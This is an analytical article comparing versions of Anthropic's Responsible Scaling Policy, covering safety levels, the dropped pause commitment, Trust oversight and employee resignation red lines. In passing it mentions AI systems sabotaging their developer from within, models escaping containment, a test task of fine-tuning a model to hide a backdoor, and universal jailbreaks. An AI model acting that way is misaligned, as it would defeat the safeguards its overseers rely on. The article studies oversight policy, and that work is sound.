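# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy revisions and staff resignation pledges

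## What the policy promised in 2023 and how it can be changed

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The RSP is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from those models, and it sets out what the company will do before it trains or releases more dangerous systems. Anthropic can change the policy itself, and had issued eight revisions by July 2026.

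An employee who wants to decide in advance what would make them quit might use Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a test, since it is public and far more specific than a mission statement. But if the company may rewrite its safety promises, their usefulness as a test depends on what the 2023 text committed Anthropic to and who has the power to change it.

### The safety levels and the promise to pause

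Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, which it defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. The general idea of a responsible scaling policy came from the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a model-testing nonprofit that later became METR. Anthropic based the policy's tiers on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens.

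Each AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered tier of security and deployment safeguards, stricter for more dangerous models. ASL-1 is for systems that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker in practice. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before first training an ASL-3 model.

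Under the commitments, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must already be in place. Anthropic needs containment measures before it may train and store the model. These are mostly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also needs deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, may use the model.

Anthropic wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling", or to delay releases, whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to meet the matching safeguards. In the same document it wrote more directly, "We commit to pause training", about any model about to become too capable for its containment measures. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

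In Version 1.0, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline of existing tools. In a footnote, it excluded other companies' language models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote that if a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

### One model through the steps

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to test a model for the next level's dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvement in methods, so a better training technique counts as more compute. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains that fine-tuning and better tools can bring to a finished model.

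Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous, with a target margin of six times in effective compute. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the tests should start to give a warning at 10 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 9.9 units, finds nothing, and tests again only after fourfold growth, at 39.6 units. The warning comes late, but the model is still about a third short of the danger point. The margin of six therefore had to be larger than the testing interval of four.

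The calculation is reliable only if the margin is placed correctly. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques.

To test for autonomy, Version 1.0 listed five placeholder tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. One was to fine-tune an open-source language model so that it hid a backdoor. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. The threshold was half the tasks, so a model that passed three of the five would reach it.

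What happens next depends on whether the ASL-3 containment measures are ready. If they are, Anthropic activates them and training goes on. If they are not, Anthropic pauses training and studies how dangerous the model really is. The policy provided for these findings:

- The test was too cautious and the model is not close to ASL-3 risk. Anthropic writes new tests, updates the policy through its formal procedure, and resumes.
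- The model is close to ASL-3 risk. Training stays stopped until Anthropic has defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.
- The model has already passed into ASL-3. Anthropic locks down access to the weights at once, and senior staff including the CEO decide whether to delete them.

Before deploying an ASL-3 model, Anthropic also had to have world-class experts attack it with its protections switched on. It could deploy the model only if they failed to extract help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

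If Anthropic made the first finding on the list, it could properly end a pause by editing the policy. Outsiders would see the tests change and training resume, and would have to rely on what Anthropic published to judge whether the old tests had been too strict.

### Who can change the text

Version 1.0 required the board of directors to approve every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), described below. Anthropic had to write any update into the document before acting on it. The company expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new level or adjusting a set of tests.

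The policy also said that Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state were scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governmental authorities, and would present the case publicly as far as possible.

Anthropic did not write that the board could loosen the policy substantially only in an emergency, although that is the natural reading of the clause. It wrote that it expected ordinary changes to be small and that it could imagine a large loosening in an emergency. The board could therefore have approved a large loosening in normal times without breaking the procedure, though this would have gone against the spirit of the clause. Anthropic also wrote in its 2023 announcement that "rapid iteration and course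 correction will almost certainly be necessary."

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from 15 October 2024, changed the amendment clause. Under this version, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for making the policy work, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company must update the public text before a change takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

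A footnote about competitors replaced the emergency passage. It covers the case where another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold (a specified level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards) without equivalent protections, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasons that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

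The condition in the 2024 footnote is easier to meet than the one in the 2023 passage. The 2023 passage described an imminent global catastrophe and required Anthropic to talk with governments before acting. Under the footnote, a careless commercial rival could be enough, and Anthropic must argue for regulation to the government but has no duty to consult it first. The footnote also makes another company's dangerous model a possible reason for lowering safeguards, whereas the 2023 policy did not accept this as an excuse when Anthropic set its own safety level. The footnote does commit Anthropic to openly admitting the risk, which the older clause did not spell out. The Version 2.0 change log, which Anthropic introduced as a description of "the most notable changes", mentions neither the new footnote nor the removal of the emergency passage.

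*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the new version, accepted the footnote's basic idea but objected to its logic. It argued that the size of a developer's own added risk is the wrong test for a responsible developer trying to win a race against reckless ones, which should accept even a large risk of its own if that lowers the total. It also argued that the footnote fails to distinguish this developer from one content to stay behind the leaders. The commentary wanted a much blunter admission as well, such as an estimate of the casualties per year to expect from Anthropic's own models.

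Later revisions, above all Version 3.0 of February 2026, changed much of the policy but kept the core of the procedure for amending it. Under Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer still propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Version 2.0 required the company to publish the new text before it took effect, but the company may now publish it the same day.

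### What the Trust can and cannot do

The Trust is the only body outside management and the board with a role in this procedure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success. A special class of shares, Class T, lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust now has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a planned stock market listing. The shares carry no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

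The Trust has a right to be consulted on changes to the RSP but cannot veto them. The trustees can advise against an amendment and, if the board adopts it anyway, replace directors afterwards. The amendment clause does not require Anthropic to publish the trustees' advice. Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to require an external review of a Risk Report, the recurring published assessment of the danger from Anthropic's models, and Anthropic has needed their approval for its choice of reviewers.

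The Trust's directors also did not hold a majority of the filled board seats in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven seats at that time, four of them the Trust's, with one of those four vacant. The CEO breaks ties, so if the Trust's three directors had opposed an amendment and the other three had backed it, Dario Amodei would have cast the deciding vote. As CEO, he is also one of the two people who propose amendments.

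*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to a provision that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz (2026) read the registration statement and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust is therefore a real check on the board's membership but a weak one on any single edit to the policy. Even when the trustees are consulted about an edit, an employee cannot infer that they agreed to it.

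### Breaking the policy and rewriting it

People who complain that Anthropic "broke" its policy may mean different things. The table distinguishes these meanings using an invented rule, which requires two outside teams to attack every new model before release.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Conduct that contradicts the version in force at the time | The company releases a model after one team has attacked it. |
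| Amendment | A change to the text through the policy's own procedure | The board consults the Trust and raises the number of teams to three. |
| Softening | An amendment that asks less of the company than the old text | The board lowers the number to one, and the change log records it. |
| Quiet softening | A softening that the change log or announcement omits or plays down | The board lowers the number to one, and the change log reads "streamlined external testing". |

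Of the four, only a breach concerns what the company does rather than what it writes. But a change to the text would itself be a breach if Anthropic put it into effect without board approval or without consulting the Trust.

Anthropic has also reported a real, though very small, breach. In a review of its first year under the policy, it said it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It judged that this and a few other lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval to six months, which would have allowed the same delay.

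This matters to anyone who ties a career decision to the policy. A personal red line is an event, such as Anthropic releasing a model without the required safeguards, that an employee has decided in advance would make them resign. It becomes a resignation pledge when the employee states it to others, alone or jointly with colleagues. An employee whose red line is "Anthropic breaches the RSP", and who applies it literally, should have resigned over a three-day delay in 2024, but should stay if the board consults the Trust and then deletes the promise to pause.

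## Checking the 2024 and 2025 revisions for weakened commitments

An employee who wants to notice weakened promises as well as broken ones has to compare the versions of the policy, not just read Anthropic's descriptions of them. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced Version 2.0 as "a more flexible and nuanced approach", which is accurate but leaves open what the company may now do that it could not do before. In May 2026, Anthropic's update page offered a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for Version 2.2 but not for Versions 2.0 or 2.1, so readers have to find the changes in those two versions themselves.

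### How to compare two versions

1. Put the old and new clauses side by side. Search by subject, because Anthropic moved and renamed many clauses in Version 2.0.
2. Ask whether Anthropic may now do something that the old text forbade. If so, the change is a softening.
3. Look for the change in the log at the end of the policy and on the update page. The two do not always match.
4. Read the company's reason last. A good reason can justify a softening, but it is still a softening.

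Lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six weakened the commitment, because Anthropic could now wait five months, which the old text forbade. The company disclosed the change in the log and gave a plausible reason: the shorter interval had led teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests.

The same steps give these results for the main changes in the three revisions:

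| Version | Old text → new text | Direction | In the change log? | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Tests every three months → every six | Softer | Yes | Rushed tests were worse tests |
| 2.0 | Sixfold safety buffer → informal forecasts | Softer | Yes | Testing is too immature to set a precise buffer |
| 2.0 | Detailed ASL-3 measures → general standards | Softer on detail, stricter on proof | Yes | Room to adapt |
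| 2.0 | Early autonomy requires ASL-3 → prompts more testing | Softer | Yes | Such abilities do not need ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | Theft must be costly for states → states that target Anthropic are out of scope | Softer | As a clarification | The model would add little to their abilities |
| 2.0 | "Containment" → "security" | Softer, mainly above ASL-3 | No | None given |
| 2.0 | Finances planned for a pause → staff told that pauses may happen | Softer | No | None given |
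| 2.0 | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model → before deploying one | Softer | No | None given |
| 2.1 | Define the next level's tests in advance → reconsider thresholds at each upgrade | Softer | In the policy, but not on the update page | Abilities do not come in neat levels |
| 2.1 | One AI research threshold → two, with separate safeguards | Mixed | In part | Clarity |
| 2.2 | A few insiders excluded from ASL-3 security → many more | Softer | Yes, but called "minor" on the update page | Theft by staff adds little risk |

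### Testing rules and the shortfalls behind them

The six-month limit in Version 2.0 is looser than it looks. Anthropic "routinely" does a preliminary check of whether a model's effective compute has grown fourfold, or the model has had six months of other improvements, since its last full assessment. If so, Anthropic does a full assessment, which should "ideally" finish within about a month. Anthropic also dropped the 2023 wording under which tests could fall due partway through a training run, though it planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first main stage of training.

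In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected to the word "routinely" in the revised policy. If Anthropic made one preliminary check after 5.5 months and the next after 7.5, it could start the full assessment well past six months and still comply. Evan Hubinger, who works on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and helped with the revision, replied that the policy already promised a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman complained that outsiders could no longer say exactly what Anthropic had committed to, but did not really expect the company to test too rarely.

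Anthropic wrote the new rules after finding that it had not fully kept the old ones. Besides the late evaluations and the tests without a planned sixfold buffer, Anthropic listed two more shortfalls on its update page. It had replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. In some tests it had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

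Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. Except for the weak elicitation, the same conduct would comply with Version 2.0, because the company doubled the interval, removed the buffer and dropped the requirement that the board approve new tests in advance.

Another unkept promise was missing from the list. In Version 1.0, Anthropic said it would publish fuller lists of its security measures after the research institute RAND released a report on protecting model weights. A commenter under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that RAND had released the report in May 2024 and no list had followed. Anthropic had set no deadline, so this was hardly a clear breach. It did publish non-binding plans for ASL-3 security with Version 2.0.

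Stein-Perlman also disputed Anthropic's statement that the risk of substantial "under-elicitation" was low, because the company's evaluators had written that they expected to have missed much of Claude 3's ability. Hubinger agreed that they had missed a significant amount, but said the model was so far below the thresholds that better methods were unlikely to show it crossing them. Stein-Perlman agreed, so their remaining disagreement was almost entirely about the wording.

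Stein-Perlman withdrew a more serious charge, that Anthropic had wrongly treated the 2023 autonomy test as a "yellow line", or early warning, when the policy made it the ASL-3 threshold itself. Hubinger explained that staff used "yellow line" for the test score above which they could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Another commenter reread the 2023 text and largely agreed with Hubinger. The policy sets the threshold at half the tasks in an appendix, but Anthropic calls those five tasks examples and placeholders there. On this reading, the threshold is half of a much wider class of tasks of similar difficulty. Stein-Perlman apologised and publicly corrected the claim.

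The same commenter doubted that five tasks would provide a good early warning. If a model can do exactly half the tasks in the wider class, and Anthropic picks five at random, the model will pass two or fewer about half the time and so appear to be below the threshold.

### General standards in place of specific measures

Version 1.0, from 2023, required experts to red-team an ASL-3 model by attacking it before deployment, which Anthropic expected to take at least "many dozens of hours" per topic. Anthropic also had to keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Under Version 2.0, Anthropic must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, and must keep any "necessary" logs. In a footnote, it declined to set a number of hours or a pass mark for red-teaming.

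Henry, who works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, argued that the new policy was weaker and vaguer. In Henry's view, Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and measures with qualitative descriptions, and so was asking the public to trust it. Someone replying under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* went through the claim item by item. They agreed that the AI research threshold was much higher and the deployment standard somewhat weaker, but did not find the security standard weaker. They also noted that the 2023 policy had been less precise than SaferAI suggested.

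Stein-Perlman at first thought the new security standard was too vague, and wanted a policy that would work even for a company that cared little about the risks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that Anthropic had become more specific about which attackers it must stop and how it would check its defences. Stein-Perlman came to agree. Nobody yet knows which measures will work best, so committing to particular ones could waste effort. But the value of a general standard depends on who judges whether the company has met it, and Stein-Perlman thought a strong version would need outside auditors.

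In Version 2.0, the judges are the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer. An Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that no third party could yet perform such an audit. A staff member of METR, the model-testing nonprofit, disagreed in part, saying that METR had limited capacity but that the bigger obstacle was whether companies would share access and information. Anthropic did add a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but this does not cover whether its models are safe.

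The new list of attackers is more precise, but it is also weaker in one respect. Version 1.0 required that states should not be able to steal an ASL-3 model "without significant expense". Version 2.0 excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. In the log, the company wrote that it had "clarified" which attackers the standard covers, without mentioning that the old standard had offered some protection against those programmes.

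The new approach is stricter in one respect, because Anthropic must now make a positive case that a model is well below a threshold or else treat the model as having crossed it. A critic commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that Anthropic had replaced predefined tests with the judgement of two executives. After a reply, the critic conceded that the 2023 policy had not required Anthropic to fix its tests in advance either, but maintained that "at least 50% of the tasks" had been a more objective trigger than a failure to make "the required showing". That is true, but the new trigger can take effect earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did.

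### The arithmetic of the AI research threshold

Under Version 1.0, a model that could do half of the autonomy tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards. In Version 2.0, a similar level of ability is only a checkpoint, at which Anthropic tests further and aims to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place. To cross the new, much higher threshold, a model must fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

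Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress in one year, measured by the effective compute of the world's most capable model. For the average it used the period from early 2018 to early 2024, and estimated yearly growth from these factors:

- 4.2-fold from more computing power
- 2.8-fold from more efficient algorithms
- 3-fold from improvements after training, which was an informal estimate

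Multiplying the three factors gives 4.2 × 2.8 × 3, or about 35-fold growth a year. Over two years, that compounds to 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

This is a higher bar than "twice as fast" may suggest. Stein-Perlman calculated that if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, progress from all other sources must become 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace. Those sources normally contribute 8.4-fold growth a year (2.8 × 3) and would have to contribute nearly 300-fold. Stein-Perlman also warned that effective compute is hard to measure, and that once Anthropic has observed a 1,000-fold year, the current pace will already be faster than that. The second problem is smaller than it seems because a projected 1,000-fold year also counts.

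In Version 3.4, Anthropic illustrates doubled progress with much smaller numbers. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, which makes a 9-fold gain, so the doubled pace is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Both texts set the threshold at two years of progress in one, so the difference between 1,000 and 81 doesn't mean that Anthropic made it about twelve times easier to reach. The 9 is only an example, and it leaves out improvements after training.

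In 2024, the baseline was the average of a fixed past period. The 2026 baseline is both the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, which leaves more to the company's judgment.

### Changes missing from the Version 2.0 log

Version 1.0, published in 2023, used the term "containment", which covered both theft of a model and a model escaping on its own during internal use. Version 2.0 refers only to "security", which it defines as protection from malicious actors. Stein-Perlman noticed the change but said it made little difference at ASL-3. Version 1.0 itself described ASL-3 models as unlikely to overcome even simple measures against escape. Omitting escape matters more for stronger models. Anthropic partly made up for the omission by expecting a "strong affirmative case" about misaligned goals for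 any model that crosses the AI research threshold.

Anthropic also dropped its promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it would instead prepare procedures for pausing and "set expectations with internal stakeholders". A company can do both and still be unable to afford a long pause. Both changes weakened Anthropic's commitments, and the company mentioned neither in the log.

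### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would know the next danger signs before it built a model that might show them.

Anthropic removed this promise in two steps. In Version 2.0, it said it was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds and would test a model against them before deploying it under ASL-3 safeguards. This moved the deadline from training to deployment. Anthropic left the change out of the log, but a commenter under Stein-Perlman's post suspected it during the first discussion of the new text.

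Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025. Anthropic wrote in its log that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. On the update page, Anthropic reported the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but did not mention the one it replaced.

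The change drew wider attention on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), published in the newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Lovely asked what a commitment means if the company can retract it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, citing the role of the board and the Trust.

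After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely included this response and clarified that a redline linked from the version history discussed the change, but noted that the 2023 promise had covered warning-sign tests as well as thresholds.

Anthropic's answer is partly right. Version 2.1 did include a threshold at which the company expected to need ASL-4 safeguards, namely a model's ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic had still not defined those safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. In 2023 it had promised to define them before even training a model like Opus 4. The version of the policy in force at the release no longer contained that promise, so the release did not breach the policy on this point.

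### Version 2.1 and AI research

Version 2.1 also split the AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 is the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, and it requires ASL-3 security. AI R&D-5 is the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development, and it requires at least ASL-4 security. The threshold numbers are easy to confuse with the ASL numbers.

The split strengthened the rule for dramatic acceleration but weakened the one for the automated researcher. In Version 2.0, Anthropic required only ASL-3 security for dramatic acceleration, though it expected both cases to need stronger security. Version 2.1 made stronger security a requirement for dramatic acceleration and dropped the expectation for the automated researcher.

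The revision also replaced the "strong affirmative case (made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation)" with an "affirmative case". The new text explains more clearly that the case must identify the main risks from misaligned goals and show how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. But it omits the words about accountability, and Anthropic's log describes the revision only as adding a threshold, separating two others and providing more detail.

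### Version 2.2 and the excluded insiders

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, eight days before applying it for the first time. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to mitigate "most insider risk", except from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", so an insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised now falls outside the standard, whereas Version 2.0 excluded only those who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised.

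The definition of "sophisticated" widens the gap further. Anthropic applies the word to any insider, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or "can request time-limited access" to them. The standard therefore no longer requires protection against theft by an ordinary engineer who can ask for an hour's access.

Anthropic explained in the log that the weapons threat ASL-3 addresses involves many people using an unguarded model. That is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all of the model's safeguards, than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. For automated AI research, Anthropic's main concern is that AI systems will sabotage the company from within, which does not depend on theft.

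A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements about a week before the launch. Lovely called this a more significant retreat than the ASL-4 change. "Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic described the old and new exclusions in both the log and the update page. But it called the revision "minor" on the update page and defined a sophisticated insider only in a footnote to the policy.

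Anthropic's reasons are open to question. If theft is an unlikely route to mass misuse, that also weakens the case for stopping outside thieves, whom the standard still covers. The claim that few employees could steal the weights depends on how many can request access, and the policy gives no figure. Because of the timing, Anthropic never had to show that its first ASL-3 model met the old standard, though this does not prove that the company would have failed it.

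## Judging whether Version 3.0 was a breach or an amendment

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause training or releases whenever safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides safety measures into those the company plans to take whatever its rivals do and those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it will promote the industry measures, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

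### What Anthropic removed and added

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Pause training or release | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Security beyond ASL-3 | Required at higher thresholds, though undefined | Recommended to the industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a case that risks are acceptable | No separate threshold |
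| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Gone, with no reason given |
| Safety goals | No Roadmap | Public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Risk assessment | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months |

In Version 3.0, Anthropic kept its existing protections but gave up promises about future ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, says that the old policy started with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did less, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

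Most of the new duties concern disclosure. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report must also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they are significantly riskier than its public ones. Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version of the report that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

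The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This gives the trustees a veto that they don't have over changes to the policy.

The Roadmap is formally weaker because Anthropic may miss or revise its goals. One early goal was an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty. The bug bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A non-binding goal can evidently get work done, although Anthropic both set this one and judged the result.

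### How the competitor conditions work

Appendix A of Version 3.0 contains what remains of the duty to pause. It works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic asks whether it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model. In Version 3.0, this meant a model that could double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress. If the answer is no, the appendix requires no delay.
2. If the answer is yes, Anthropic asks whether it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it does, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
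3. If competitors are close, Anthropic asks whether it has strong evidence that all of them can make strong safety arguments of this kind. If so, it must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.
4. Otherwise, Anthropic has no duty to delay.

Suppose two rivals are about to build highly capable models. One publishes a convincing safety argument and the other publishes nothing. Anthropic lacks strong evidence about the second rival, so it may go ahead.

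Anthropic is therefore more likely to go ahead when information is missing, and it warned that it would often not know enough to tell whether a condition applied. Its duty when it has a lead is also likely to be short-lived, because a pause uses up the lead.

In the appendix, Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic need not delay anything in the meantime.

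### Testing the collective-action argument

Anthropic justified the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argued that the total danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

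A pause at Anthropic would remove the risk from its own new models, along with whatever good the company does by competing. It would not in itself make a rival's model more dangerous. If, for illustration, Anthropic's models add two units of risk and its research and example remove three from rivals' models, a pause raises total risk by one unit. If its research and example remove only one, a pause lowers the total by one. The argument therefore depends on how much good Anthropic does at the frontier, but the policy gives no estimate of that good or of the risk from Anthropic's models.

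Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible warning that could push others to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected that in the current political climate a pause would instead make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for competitors to raise money and recruit. He also doubted that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer a joint slowdown, because some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, conditional promises like those in Appendix A will not persuade those companies to slow down.

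The claim that Anthropic must stay at the frontier is weaker than the company has sometimes made it sound. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company has said "you can't do safety from second place". Its CEO, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread because recruits, customers and the media reward them, and that a leading company can spread them more forcefully. But he wrote in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still have this effect to some extent. He also acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

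Anthropic's history supports the footnote. In its announcement of Version 3.0, Anthropic counted it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy. At the time, Claude 2 was behind OpenAI's GPT-4. This suggests that a delay of a few months need not destroy a company's influence, though it does not show that a company could drop out for years and keep its influence, because Anthropic was close to the frontier.

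The argument is therefore strongest against a very long pause, which Karnofsky feared. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers at thresholds that Anthropic's leadership thought the company might reach within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models severely enough to have a similar effect.

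### The case that this was an amendment

Every version of the policy had included a procedure for changing it, and the board had the power to approve this change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported confirmation that the board had approved the new text, though only "very recently". Anthropic published Version 3.0 on its effective date rather than before it. That is at most a technical lapse under the old rules, and the critics' main complaint was not about procedure.

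Version 3.0 was therefore an amendment that greatly softened the policy. Company officials publicly discussed the dropped pledge with TIME magazine, but Anthropic's own documents were less direct. The change log entry calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which explains the move away from unilateral commitments at length but never mentions the promise to pause.

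Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, defended the change on its merits. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He said the aims were to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. In his view, the policy pushed Anthropic to make its models harder to jailbreak because that target was ambitious but achievable. He thought the later targets were not, and that the prospect of a pause gave the company a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold.

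He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They considered three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the 2024 exception for careless competitors, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. Anthropic could also have left the promise in place until reaching a threshold forced the decision. Karnofsky leaned against waiting but did not think it would obviously have been wrong.

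They still worried that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reporting, and that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework". They thought Anthropic could have made some binding promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum level of staffing for its Roadmap goals. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

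### The case that Anthropic broke faith

A commenter on Karnofsky's defence said that on "more than a dozen occasions" Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz identified the commenter as Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka said employees had also told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He said Karnofsky was an exception and had described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment.

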